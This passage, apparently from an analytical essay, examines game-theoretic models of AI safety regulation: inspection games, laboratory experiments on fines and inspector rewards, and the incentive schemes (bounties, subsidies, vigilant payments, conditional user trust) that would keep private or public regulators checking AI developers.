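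To see why, take the ratio of enforcing regulators to shirking ones, *z* / (1 − *z*). Under the replicator equation, its logarithm changes at a simple rate:

rate of change of ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)) = *r* × (violating share) − c_R

After one full loop the ratio returns to its starting value, so the rises and falls on the right-hand side must cancel out. This requires the violating share to average c_R / *r* over the loop. The corresponding equation for developers gives an average enforcing share of c_P / *u*. Neither result depends on the size of the loop, so the average is still two thirds even in a market that swings between very low and almost perfect compliance.

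Average compliance can conceal a lot of harm when a violation can't be reversed. If a developer releases an unsafe model that anyone can copy, complying later does not undo the release. A few lax months followed by a few strict ones may be no worse than steady, mediocre compliance when the developer can withdraw and repair the unsafe product.

Users also have to stay in the market, and a larger reward helps with this. If unsafe AI harms users, they gain from trusting AI only when compliance is above a break-even level. By the same averaging argument, a market close to full trust will tend to stay there if average compliance is above that level, even if compliance sometimes dips below it. This requires a net reward larger than c_R × (1 − ε), where ε × b_U is what a user gets from an unsafe system. The reward has to exceed 0.75 when an unsafe system does half as much harm as a safe one does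 good, and 5 when it does nine times as much. A market that starts far from full trust can collapse even when the reward is above this threshold, as happened in the simulation with ε = −1 and a net reward of 1.5.

### Developers and regulators that differ

The analysis so far assumes that all developers have the same cost of complying and all regulators have the same cost of checking. Large differences in these costs change Tsebelis's result, but he argues that it survives small ones, because behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium as the differences shrink.

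Suppose developers' compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same average of 0.5 as before. Regulators still break even when the violating share is c_R / *r*, so a larger reward still has to lower violations. But developers with the lowest compliance costs comply first, and the others comply only under a stronger threat of enforcement. As the net reward rises from 1 to 1.5 to 3, violations fall from a half to a third to a sixth, as before, but the enforcing share rises from 33 to 44 to 56 per cent. A larger reward therefore leaves enforcement unchanged only if developers have similar compliance costs.

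Differences among regulators similarly change the effect of fines. Suppose checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all developers have a compliance cost of 0.5, and the net reward stays at 1.5. With a fine of 1.5, a third of regulators must enforce at equilibrium. These are the regulators with costs below one third, and the one with the highest cost breaks even when two ninths of developers violate. If the government doubles the fine, only the sixth of regulators with the lowest costs need to enforce, and they keep checking even when just one ninth of developers violate. Doubling the fine therefore halves violations, contrary to the theorem.

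Real markets contain both kinds of difference. A large laboratory with an established safety team can spend a smaller share of its income on compliance than a start-up, and a regulator with its own computing hardware can check more cheaply than one that has to rent it. Rewards and fines would therefore each affect both laboratories and regulators to some degree.

### A regulator that commits first

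The inspection game also assumes that neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. A single national agency might be able to, either by publishing an inspection rate or because the law fixes one. Developers would then know how likely an inspection is when they decide whether to comply.

In the model with identical developers, all of them comply if the announced rate is just above c_P / *u*, which is one third here, and all of them violate if it is just below. An agency that cares only about money compares its returns at these two rates. At the higher rate, it pays for checks that find no violations and loses about 0.17 per encounter. At the lower rate, it catches about a third of the developers, all of whom are violating, and gains about 0.33 per encounter if the net reward is 1.5. It will therefore choose the lower rate, and every developer will violate. Every developer will also violate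 if the net reward is too small to cover the cost of checking, because the agency will then not check at all.

This conclusion is more pessimistic than the one for a population of regulators that copy one another, where raising the reward at least reduced violations. An agency that foresees how developers will react, and depends on rewards for catching violators, has a financial reason to let violators keep operating.

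Most agencies care about more than income. Suppose that each violation lowers the agency's payoff by 0.5 because it loses public standing, whether or not it catches the violator. Preventing all violations still gives it a payoff of -0.17 per encounter. Allowing them gives it -0.33 if the net reward is 1, but 0.33 if the net reward is 3. The two options are equal at a net reward of 1.5. Below that, the agency deters every violation, as it would with no reward. Above that, the reward outweighs its concern for its standing, and every developer violates the rules. The change is abrupt because the developers are identical. If their compliance costs varied, it would be more gradual.

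In this version, heavier fines again serve to deter violations. If the punishment rises from 1.5 to 3, the agency can deter everyone by inspecting one case in six. Deterrence then takes fewer inspections, and the agency gains less from tolerating violations because it would have to keep its inspection rate below one in six. It now prefers full compliance at any net reward below 3.

Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium also holds if the police move first, because a patrol rate that is too high would stop all violations and give the police a reason to cut back, while one that is too low would encourage violations and give them a reason to patrol more. But if the police can adjust the rate afterwards, they have not committed to it. If they do commit, the inspection rate stays close to his formula, but the violation rate can be zero or 100 per cent.

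It is hard for the agency to commit to an inspection rate, because once developers comply, it saves money on each inspection it quietly skips. Developers therefore need to be able to see the true rate, and something has to hold the agency to it. A private regulator in a market of fifty is in an even weaker position, because its own inspection rate hardly changes the risk that a typical developer faces, so it has little to gain from announcing one.

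### What people do in the laboratory

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports the most direct test of larger rewards for inspectors, an experiment with 200 subjects. Some played citizens, who could steal money from each other, and the others played inspectors, who could pay to detect theft. When inspectors stood to gain more from inspecting, citizens stole less, as the mixed-strategy equilibrium predicts. Inspectors also inspected more, although in that equilibrium their inspection rate would stay the same.

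Experiments on fines have produced the same partial agreement. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment with 196 subjects over ten sessions at the University of Leipzig. Subjects first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Each was then either a potential thief or an inspector for all 30 rounds, and in each round the computer randomly grouped two thieves with two inspectors. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points, and catching a thief earned 10. A caught thief lost 6 points in the low-fine rounds and 25 in the high-fine rounds. Half of the experiment began with 15 low-fine rounds and the other half with 15 high-fine rounds, so that the order could not account for the result.

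With these payoffs, half of the potential thieves steal in equilibrium, whichever fine applies. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fine, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low fine, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
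| High fine, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High fine, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The heavier fine reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would expect, though by much less than the predicted fall from 83 to 20 per cent. It also reduced theft, and this effect was stronger. Many subjects chose the option that paid less on average. In the low-fine rounds that came first, about 60 per cent of potential thieves stole, so an inspection earned 6 points on average and cost 5, but only about half of the inspectors inspected. In the high-fine rounds that came second, a thief could expect to lose nearly 9 points in fines for a gain of 5, but about four in ten potential thieves still stole.

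Rauhut and Junker attribute this to bounded rationality, or people's imperfect reasoning about their opponents. They simulated players who tracked how often they had met theft or inspection and responded to that record. Players who did this without error swung back and forth, with average rates close to the predicted ones, much like the populations in the AI model. When random noise influenced each decision about as much as calculation did, the simulated rates resembled the human ones. This match gives their explanation only limited support because, as they acknowledge, their results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

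Differences between people could also explain the data. Each subject's choices were strongly correlated across rounds, for both thieves and inspectors, which suggests that some people were more willing to steal or to inspect than others. If people in both roles differ this way, rewards and fines should each affect both theft and inspection, even if everyone calculates perfectly.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) also has 196 subjects and the same two roles, so it may well draw on the same sessions and should not count as separate confirmation. It adds that people learn slowly in inspection games. This matters for AI because developers and regulators meet rarely. A developer that releases two major models a year would need fifteen years to complete 30 rounds. The short-run effects of a change in rewards or fines, in which each side responds mainly to its own incentives, could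 therefore last longer than the policy.

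## Paying for effort, for catches, or for missing nothing

A reward for catching violations brings a regulator no income once all developers comply. To keep regulators checking at that point, a government has to pay them in some other way. It could fund them unconditionally, pay for each check, or pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed a violation.

### Grants and subsidies

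A flat grant doesn't make enforcing more profitable than shirking, because the regulator receives it either way. Suppose that in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, a government doubles the regulator's funding from 4 to 8. When everyone cooperates, an enforcing regulator now earns 7.5 and a shirking one earns 8, so shirking still pays 0.5 more. The grant does help a regulator that wants to enforce but can't afford to. In the runs with expensive enforcement, checking cost 5 and the regulator earned only 4, so even a conscientious one would have needed outside money.

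An enforcement subsidy goes only to regulators that check. Let *s* be the payment for each check, whatever the check finds. With *x* as the share of users who trust and *y* as the share of developers that comply, the regulator's gain becomes:

regulator's gain from enforcing = *s* − c_R − *x* × (1 − *y*) × *v*

At full cooperation the last term is zero, which leaves *s* − c_R. The first regulator to stop checking saves c_R, the cost of a check, but loses the subsidy *s*, so it is worse off if the subsidy exceeds that cost. Full cooperation is then stable, provided that the punishment for violations also exceeds the cost of complying. If a check costs 0.5 and the subsidy is 0.6, an enforcing regulator earns 4.1 and a shirking one earns 4.

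A market may still fail to reach that state. If every developer violates the rules, an enforcing regulator also spends 0.5 on punishing each one, and a subsidy of 0.6 leaves it 0.4 worse off than a shirker. If users gain something even from unsafe systems, a market that starts this way will stay this way. It can only escape if the government raises the subsidy above 1 or reimburses regulators for each punishment, which amounts to a small catch reward. If unsafe systems harm users, the market can instead get stuck after users have left, with developers ignoring the rules and regulators still collecting the subsidy for checking products that nobody uses.

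If the government subsidises every check, the subsidy costs 0.6 per encounter at full cooperation. A catch reward worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing is cheaper, averaging 0.22 per encounter, but it leaves a third of developers violating. Developers comply as long as more than a third of regulators enforce, so the government doesn't need to subsidise every check. It could subsidise checks in a random 40 per cent of encounters, without developers knowing in advance which ones. That would deter all developers and cost 0.24 per encounter.

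### The trouble with paying for checks

An enforcement subsidy works only if the government can tell a real check from an empty one. Suppose a real check costs a regulator 0.5, while an empty one costs 0.1 and produces a report that looks the same but could not have uncovered anything. If both earn the same subsidy, the regulator keeps 0.4 more by doing the empty check. Raising the subsidy doesn't change this difference, because anyone who files a report receives the increase.

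The government can restore the incentive to do real checks by recognising some empty reports and refusing to pay for them. If it recognises a fraction *q* of them and the subsidy is *s*, a real check pays better than ticking boxes when *q* × *s* exceeds the cost saved by ticking boxes. If *q* is one fifth and the saving is 0.4, the subsidy has to exceed 2, which is four times the cost of a real check. The government can recognise empty reports by using back-checks, for example, which are second, independent inspections of a sample of an auditor's work.

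Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, identified a more general problem. When tasks compete for a worker's time, tying pay more closely to the tasks that the employer can measure well draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do best with weak incentives, or none, even for a task that it can measure perfectly. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

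An AI evaluation has the same mixture of tasks. A government can count the documents that a regulator reviewed and the standard tests that it ran. It's much harder to judge an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, because a regulator can report "nothing found" after two months of honest work or after a single afternoon. A regulator that is paid per completed evaluation loses income when it searches for an extra week, because it could have spent that week completing another evaluation, and a larger payment increases the loss.

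Bova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. Governance audits check whether a company follows set procedures, and they are by far the most common kind in current regulatory frameworks. Empirical audits measure how a deployed system affects people, and technical audits look for ways it can fail. Only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence about the system, and they can be extremely expensive. A subsidy at a single rate per audit would therefore pay mostly for governance audits.

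The multitask argument also makes flat grants look better than the payoff comparison does. Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes that workers will do some work without an incentive. If a regulator's staff care about safety, a flat grant at least gives them no reason to rush the work that nobody can measure. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, regulators are not motivated by concern for safety.

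### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would have the government judge regulators by their results instead of their activity. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) suggested that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which could be for-profit or non-profit. A private regulator's authority would come from its contract with the company and from a government authorisation to impose requirements and collect fines. The government would license several regulators in each field, so that they compete for customers.

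Hadfield and Clark (2023) developed the idea further in a longer article, *Regulatory Markets*. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes that regulation has to achieve, then audits the regulators against them. An outcome could be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving vehicles. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, while private firms would work out how to test for it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build the testing technology that AI requires, though they don't expect regulatory markets to suit every case. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

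A licensed regulator collects fees even when every company complies. It can lose that income if the government finds that it missed the required outcomes and withdraws or does not renew its licence. If the government never checks the regulator's results, a regulator that stops checking companies keeps its fees and saves the cost of the checks. It may even attract more customers, because companies choose which regulator to hire.

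### What companies do when they can see the regulator's quality

Bova and colleagues modelled a market of this kind to find out which government payments would make private regulators invest in good tools. A high-quality regulator invests in the tools and staff needed to evaluate advanced systems, and a low-quality one does not. Fees don't cover the investment, so without a government payment a high-quality regulator's net profit (r_h) is −1, while a low-quality regulator's (r_l) is 0. They set the probability of detecting an unsafe company at 0.6 for a high-quality regulator (p_h) and 0 for a low-quality one (p_l).

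The companies compete in pairs for a prize. A company that skips safety work develops its system faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. In the main example, it develops 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 per cent risk of disaster. A company caught skipping safety work must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

A regulator's quality can change whether a company earns more by being safe or unsafe. In the simulations, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time and safety work costs 1. Against an unsafe rival, a company with a low-quality regulator earns 30 if it is also unsafe and loses 1 if it is safe, because the rival always wins. With a high-quality regulator, it earns 39 if it is safe and about 25 if it is unsafe.

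Companies in the model see the regulator's quality before deciding how safely to work. They can be always safe, never safe, or conditional, meaning safe only under a high-quality regulator. The table shows what a regulator earns for each company it oversees when the government payment, *g*, is 1.2.

| Companies | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
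|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | r_h = −1 | r_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g = 1.2 |
| never safe | r_h + g × p_h = −0.28 | r_l + g × p_l = 0 | r_h + g × p_h² = −0.57 | r_l + g × p_l² = 0 |
| conditional | r_h = −1 | r_l + g × p_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g × p_l² = 0 |

The bounty pays regulators for catching unsafe companies. Under the vigilant incentive, every regulator receives the payment but has to return it if it misses an unsafe company. The detection rate is squared, probably because companies race in pairs and a regulator has to catch both to keep the payment.

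### Why the bounty fails

A regulator that looks ahead will expect companies to be safe if it invests in high quality and unsafe if it doesn't. Under the bounty, it would spend 1 on high quality and earn nothing, because there would be no violators to catch. With low quality, it would spend nothing and earn nothing, because it couldn't detect the violators. It therefore chooses low quality, which gives it a payoff of 0 instead of −1.

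The size of the bounty doesn't affect this comparison, because a high-quality regulator never collects it. But if low-quality regulators can detect a few violations, a larger bounty makes matters worse. With a detection probability p_l of 0.1 and a bounty of 3, a low-quality regulator earns an expected 0.3 from violations that its weak detection encourages.

Regulators that copy their peers might respond to a larger bounty, at least for a time. A bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of high quality even if no company is ever safe; it would have to exceed about 1.67. At a bounty of 3, a high-quality regulator surrounded by companies that are never safe earns 0.8 while its low-quality peers earn nothing, so high quality spreads. Companies then become safe, and regulators stop earning bounties and let their quality decline.

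Once most companies are conditional, enforcement has trouble restarting. If a regulator invests again, its companies turn safe immediately, so it loses 1. Enforcement can restart only after enough companies have drifted into never being safe, which does not lower their payoff while every regulator is of low quality. A large bounty would therefore produce occasional spells of enforcement, much like the cycles in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Bova and colleagues conclude that spending more on bounties cannot reduce risk. That follows for a regulator that looks ahead, but their simulations of a pure bounty use a payment of 1.2, which is too small to start a spell of enforcement.

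They also object that a regulator dependent on catching violations has a reason to exaggerate or invent them, especially when companies are behaving well. They add that bounties set regulators against companies, even though many of the people who argue for AI safety work inside those companies.

Software companies run successful "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. A company that offers one wants to hear about its flaws, and usually it only has to spend time on repairs afterwards. Bova and colleagues expect that the problems in their model would appear if a regulator started punishing companies based on those reports.

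### Losing the payment after a miss

Under the vigilant incentive, a high-quality regulator with conditional companies keeps the payment of 1.2 and ends up with 0.2. If it drops its quality, it saves 1, but its companies become unsafe, it misses them and it loses the whole payment. High quality pays better when:

*g* > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

The numerator is what a regulator saves by choosing low quality. When low-quality regulators detect nothing, the denominator is 1 and any payment above 1 is enough. If these regulators catch each violator with probability 0.5, the payment has to exceed 1.33, so a payment of 1.2 would be too low. The government then pays more for a smaller improvement in detection.

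The result is similar when regulators copy one another. Suppose all fifty regulators are of low quality and all companies are conditional. If one regulator invests, the companies it oversees become safe. It keeps its payment while the other forty-nine lose theirs, so they have a reason to copy it. Under a bounty, the regulator that invested would have earned 1 less than each of the others.

In the payoff table, the vigilant incentive does better only in the bottom row, where companies adjust to the regulator they face. When companies are always safe, a high-quality regulator earns 1 less than a low-quality one under either scheme. The high-quality regulator also earns less under both schemes when companies are never safe, at this level of payment.

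In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, developers cannot see in advance whether a regulator enforces. A vigilant incentive there would have exactly the same effect as a catch reward. If every regulator receives a payment *G* and loses it after letting a violator through, then:

regulator's gain from enforcing = −c_R + *x* × (1 − *y*) × (*G* − *v*)

This is the catch-reward formula with *G* in place of the reward. Avoiding a loss of 2 per violator is worth as much as earning 2 per violator, and both are worth nothing when there are no violators, so full cooperation remains unstable. The vigilant incentive can sustain enforcement only if companies quickly start violating the rules when their own regulator is lax.

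Companies may well be able to judge a regulator's quality, because they deal with its staff, see which tests it runs and know whether it has the computing hardware for a serious evaluation. Bova and colleagues assume that the government lacks this information, but they acknowledge that it may be able to identify good regulators in advance if evaluating a system is especially expensive. The government could then pay for quality directly, as an enforcement subsidy does, without waiting for a regulator to miss something.

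### Complacency returns

As long as all regulators are high quality, conditional companies behave the same as companies that are always safe and earn the same, so nothing stops the market from drifting from conditional companies to always-safe ones. This could happen if companies dismantle whatever they used to judge their regulators, or if their staff come to take safety work for granted.

Once all companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2. There is nothing to miss, so every regulator keeps the payment, and the low-quality ones save the cost of quality. Low quality spreads, and some companies then discover that they can cut safety work without getting caught. Bova and colleagues found this path "somewhat probable" in their simulations, and they give it as one reason why some regulators stay at low quality where high quality would do the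 most good. The vigilant incentive made high quality common in those conditions, but not permanent.

A government could counter the drift by planting faults, for instance by having regulators evaluate a system with a known defect. Suppose it does this in a quarter of evaluations, and that a low-quality regulator misses every planted fault while a high-quality one misses 40 per cent. For high quality to pay in a market where every company is safe, *g* would have to exceed 1 / (0.25 × 0.6), or about 6.7. That is a high price, but planting faults, unlike a bounty, still works when nobody violates the rules.

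Bova and colleagues also varied their assumptions:

- They replaced part of the vigilant incentive with a bounty. A 10 per cent share weakened the scheme slightly, and a 20 per cent share destroyed it. This has a simple explanation. With 20 per cent of the money in bounties, the vigilant part falls from 1.2 to 0.96, which no longer covers the cost of quality. A total payment of 2 could include a bounty share of up to a half.
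- They reduced the number of regulators from 50 to 10, which changed nothing, and then the number of companies from 50 to 10. With fewer companies, behaviour became more random and the incentive lost some of its effect. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so this result bears directly on them.
- They raised the payment to 2 and reported that high quality then pays even when companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. Their payoff table gives a different answer. A high-quality regulator facing companies that are never safe would earn −1 + 2 × 0.36 = −0.28, and it would break even only at a payment of about 2.8.
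- They added a penalty for regulators that negligently failed to prevent a disaster. A high enough penalty eliminated low-quality regulators except where the risk was very low. But if it could also fall on careful regulators, Bova and colleagues warn, nobody might enter the market at all.

### Over-regulation, and the comparison with a public regulator

A payment that keeps regulators active can also lead to what Bova and colleagues call over-regulation, where regulators slow companies down even though society would prefer the companies to take the risk. If skipping safety work makes development *k* times as fast, society is better off with safety, by their measure of welfare, when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*k*. Competing companies choose safety without a regulator only when the risk is above about 1 − 1/(3*k*). (The paper prints both inequalities in reverse, but its examples fit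 the versions given here.) Regulation helps in the "dilemma zone" between these two thresholds, which runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent risk when *k* is 1.5.

Within the model, the government can limit over-regulation by keeping the payment just above the minimum. Regulators then invest if their quality deters companies, and stop if it doesn't. A larger payment makes more of them invest in the dilemma zone but also keeps them investing outside it. The detection rate can also be too high. A rate of around 0.6 brought companies' behaviour closest to what scores highest on the welfare measure, and much higher rates made companies act safely even where speed scores higher.

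As an illustration, Bova and colleagues supposed that large language models carry a risk of disaster of about 50 per cent and that skipping safety work makes development about four times as fast. On those assumptions the dilemma zone starts at a risk of 75 per cent, so they concluded that auditing would mainly bring over-regulation. The basic model's welfare measure accepts an even chance of disaster because it adds up only the companies' own payoffs, and in the model a disaster harms only the company that caused it.

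They address this by including harm to others in their model. When that harm reaches a fifth of the benefit of having the technology early, regulators improve welfare significantly, and when it is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. Anyone who thinks an AI disaster would mostly hurt people outside the company can therefore give the warning about over-regulation much less weight and justify larger payments.

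They also compared private regulators with a public regulator that has the same detection rate. The public regulator did better in the dilemma zone, where it deterred every company, but it also punished risk-taking outside the zone and caused far more over-regulation. Private regulators did better under uncertainty because they give up when the payments aren't worth the effort. The comparison favours the public regulator in one important respect, because the model assumes that the government always aims for high quality. A government that could save money by neglecting enforcement, as agencies in the other models can, might not deter anyone.

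### Who looks for the misses

The vigilant incentive depends on a second monitor that discovers misses. Bova and colleagues leave this monitor's cost out of their payoff table and assume that it discovers every miss.

Suppose instead that the monitor finds only a fraction *m* of misses. A low-quality regulator with conditional companies keeps its payment whenever the monitor overlooks a miss, so high quality is worthwhile for the regulator only if *m* times the payment *g* is greater than 1. A payment of 1.2 is enough if the monitor finds more than 83 per cent of misses. If it finds half, the payment has to exceed 2, and if it finds a tenth, the payment has to exceed 10. Each regulator receives this sum for every company it oversees, including those that comply, so a penalty for each discovered miss would be cheaper for the government. If the regulator lost the payment of 1.2 and also paid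 a penalty of 5 for each discovered miss, the monitor would need to find only about 16 per cent of misses.

The monitor would struggle to judge regulators by accidents alone, because there will be few if regulators do their job, and some failures may not show up until they have done great harm. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments might instead judge regulators by their ability to spot smaller lapses. They caution that the methods for finding small lapses have to overlap with those for finding serious risks. Otherwise regulators would become good at whatever the government counts, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described.

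A government could avoid the wait by re-examining a random sample of the systems that private regulators had approved. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a similar check in a setting where one AI model solves problems and another audits the answers. A hidden random review of answers that the auditor did not flag keeps the auditor's missed errors visible.

Financial auditing already has a second layer of this kind, and Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, modelled how it affects the first. An auditor examines a firm's project, which may be good or bad, and can put more or less effort into detecting a bad one. If the auditor approves a bad project and a later check exposes the mistake, the auditor suffers a loss. Its best level of effort is:

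effort = share of bad projects × auditor's loss × chance of a later check / *k*

Here *k* measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome. The auditor makes no effort if nobody checks later or if there are no bad projects. With a loss of 0.8, *k* equal to 1 and a later check in half of all cases, effort is 0.2 when half of the projects are bad and 0.02 when one in twenty is.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways to organise the later check. American auditors mainly relied on peer review before 2002. In peer review, an experienced colleague sees signs of whether an audit went wrong and decides how closely to look. Inspection by an independent public body then replaced peer review for the audits of public companies. The inspector sees no such signs but commits in advance to how much to check. Peer review is better only if the reviewer's information is good enough, and committing in advance becomes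 more attractive as checks become more expensive.

Peer reviewers also look less closely when they expect auditors to be diligent, which partly offsets stronger incentives for auditors. For advanced AI, where checks are expensive and few people can yet recognise a poor evaluation from the outside, both considerations favour a fixed rate of back-checks.

The second monitor also needs a reason to check, and paying it only for the misses it finds would repeat the original mistake. In Gao and colleagues' model, a party that represents investors does the later check. It doesn't need a reward because it bears the loss if a bad project goes ahead. A government agency is in that position only to the extent that it also suffers when the public is harmed.

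Bova and colleagues point out that taxpayers, AI companies or users would have to fund the scheme. The government has to pay for high quality and for the monitor, and perhaps also pay private regulators to enter a business in which one miss could ruin them. Companies might pay willingly if a respected regulator's approval helped them win customers, but they might also pay for leniency.

### Regulators that lose by doing nothing

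A model from August 2026 reaches full cooperation without a second monitor. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* concerns AI companies that can produce true or false information, users who can adopt or ignore it, and government regulators who can act or not. A regulator that acts pays a cost, C_3, and receives a benefit for governing well, B_g. It also receives a return, R_2, if users adopt true information. A regulator that does nothing suffers a loss, D_g, which stands for damage to public trust. The gain is:

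regulator's gain from acting = (share of companies producing true information) × (share of users adopting) × R_2 + B_g + D_g − C_3

The first term grows as companies and users cooperate, whereas income from a catch reward shrinks. At full cooperation it equals R_2, so regulators keep acting if:

B_g + D_g + R_2 > C_3

Two further conditions apply. For companies, the income from true information, the regulator's rewards and punishments, and the reputational damage from lying must together outweigh the cost of producing true information. For users, the value of accurate information plus what they would miss by ignoring it must exceed the cost of using it.

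In the simulation that reached full cooperation, B_g was 6, D_g was 5, R_2 was 4 and C_3 was 10. An active regulator therefore ended up with 0 and an inactive one with −5, so regulators acted only to avoid the loss.

The regulator's condition has the same form as the one for an enforcement subsidy, with B_g + D_g + R_2 as the subsidy and C_3 as the cost of a check. It also has the same weakness, that the regulator's payoff has to depend on whether it acted. The loss D_g is supposed to come from the spread of misinformation, but in the payoff table an inactive regulator suffers it even when every company tells the truth. If the public blamed regulators only after misinformation had spread, D_g would be zero at full cooperation. With the simulation's values, an inactive regulator would then earn 0, the same as an active one, so regulators that lapsed would have no incentive to start acting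 again.

An inactive regulator doesn't receive the return R_2, even if users are adopting true information. If the benefits of a healthy information market reached the government whether or not the regulator acted, R_2 would cancel out of the comparison, as a flat grant does. With the simulation's values, the regulator's payoff would then be −1 for doing nothing and 0 for acting, so acting would still be better, but only by 1. If D_g were also zero, the payoff would be 4 for doing nothing and 0 for acting.

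## Public trust and reputation as the regulator's reward

The second remedy that Alalawi and colleagues considered is conditional trust, in which users adopt a product only if its regulator has a public record of enforcing the rules. This makes the regulator's income depend on users' trust. A regulator that shirks saves the cost of checking but loses its funding, b_R, which it would have kept in the base model.

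According to *Media and responsible AI governance*, AI adoption could fund regulation in at least two ways. The government could pay for regulators with a tax on AI product sales, or it could invest more in regulation as more people use AI.

### The condition for stable cooperation

The table gives the payoffs when a user trusts conditionally. The payoffs for a user who declines are the same as before.

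| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complies | enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| complies | shirks | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| violates | enforces | ε × b_U | b_P − *u* | b_R − c_R − *v* + b_fo |
| violates | shirks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *x* as the share of users who trust and *y* as the share of developers that comply, the regulator's gain becomes:

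regulator's gain from enforcing = −c_R + *x* × b_R + *x* × (1 − *y*) × (b_fo − *v*)

The new term, *x* × b_R, does not shrink as developers start to comply. At full cooperation *x* and *y* are both 1, so the catch reward drops out and the gain is b_R − c_R. The developer's gain from complying is the same as in the base model, and at full cooperation it equals *u* − c_P. A user who stopped trusting would lose b_U. Full cooperation is therefore stable if:

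b_R > c_R and *u* > c_P

The March 2024 preprint omits this stability analysis on the grounds that it resembles the one for the catch reward. The two analyses use the same method but reach opposite results at full cooperation. *Media and responsible AI governance* later included both inequalities and a third for the media.

The reported runs meet the condition, since with funding of 4 and a checking cost of 0.5, a regulator at full cooperation earns 3.5 if it enforces and nothing if it shirks. In the simulations with 100 actors in each group, conditional trust produced full cooperation at every catch reward that Alalawi and colleagues tried, whether unsafe AI harmed users or still gave them some benefit. A single shirker's chance of converting 99 enforcing regulators falls from about 4.9 per cent to below one in a thousand trillion. Cooperation is more likely to break down through a developer,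 since a lone violator has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of converting the other developers.

Full cooperation is unstable with a checking cost of 5, because the regulator then earns −1 if it enforces and 0 if it shirks. When unsafe AI harmed users, there was no trust, safety or enforcement in the runs. When unsafe AI still benefited users, a large enough catch reward produced the same cycle of enforcement and violation as in the base model. Conditional trust also lowered adoption in that case, because users went without unchecked products that would have been of some use to them.

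### What the catch reward still does

A catch reward can help enforcement to start. Where no developer complies, enforcing pays once the share of trusting users passes:

c_R / (b_R + b_fo − *v*)

When enforcement costs little, this threshold is 12.5 per cent if the reward only covers the cost of punishing, and 9.1 per cent if it exceeds that cost by 1.5. Once developers comply, regulators keep enforcing to protect their funding. The reward makes more difference when checking costs 5. A regulator surrounded by violators will then enforce only if the reward exceeds 1.5, compared with 5.5 without conditional trust.

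Enforcement can also fail after it has started. If unsafe AI harms users half as much as safe AI benefits them, a market that starts with only 10 per cent of each population cooperating collapses, as it did under a catch reward alone.

A market that starts at 50 per cent does better. At ε = −1, where unsafe AI does as much harm as safe AI does good, the catch reward alone could not prevent a collapse from that starting point. With conditional trust added to the same reward, regulators start enforcing quickly enough to deter unsafe development before users leave, and the equations lead to full cooperation.

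A collapse is also easier to reverse under conditional trust. When no regulator enforces, conditional users don't adopt AI, so they lose nothing by being willing to trust. Their number can drift upwards by chance until regulators benefit from enforcing again. This probably explains why the runs with 100 actors reached full cooperation even when unsafe AI harmed users.

### How many users have to pay attention

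Users in this model can trust conditionally or not at all. They can't adopt AI without checking the regulator's record, although many real users would.

Suppose that everyone is cooperating, but only a share *k* of users look at the record and the rest adopt regardless. A regulator that shirks saves c_R but loses *k* × b_R, so it keeps enforcing as long as *k* is above c_R / b_R. When the enforcement cost c_R is 0.5, this threshold is 12.5 per cent, so a minority of users who look at the record can protect the rest. If c_R were 2, half of users would have to look, and if it were 5, the regulator would shirk even if all of them did.

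That minority is hard to maintain. When every regulator enforces, attentive and inattentive users adopt the same safe products and get the same benefit. If looking up a record takes any time or money, the inattentive do slightly better, and others copy them. Once attention drops below the threshold, regulators can shirk without losing much income. Conditional trust thus shifts the problem from getting regulators to enforce to getting users to keep checking even though they find nothing wrong.

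Users' attention can recover if unsafe AI harms them, because attentive users avoid the harm and others start to copy them. If unsafe AI still gives users some benefit, inattentive users do better even when nobody enforces the rules, and attention does not return.

Users also need to know how each individual regulator behaves. Suppose there are fifty regulators, and users know only what proportion of them enforce the rules and adopt at the same rate. A regulator that shirks then saves 0.5 but lowers its own funding by only a fiftieth of 4, or 0.08. Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of AI models so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that regulators publish their planned tests in advance and later explain any changes, which would help outsiders recognise a careful regulator. Under either measure, somebody still has to read and judge the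 published material.

### Journalists as the source of information

The commentators in *Media and responsible AI governance* advise users. One who investigates pays a cost, c_I, and always gives correct advice. One who doesn't investigate gives wrong advice with probability p_w. Correct advice earns the commentator a reputational benefit, b_I, and wrong advice costs it c_w. When users follow commentators, investigating pays if:

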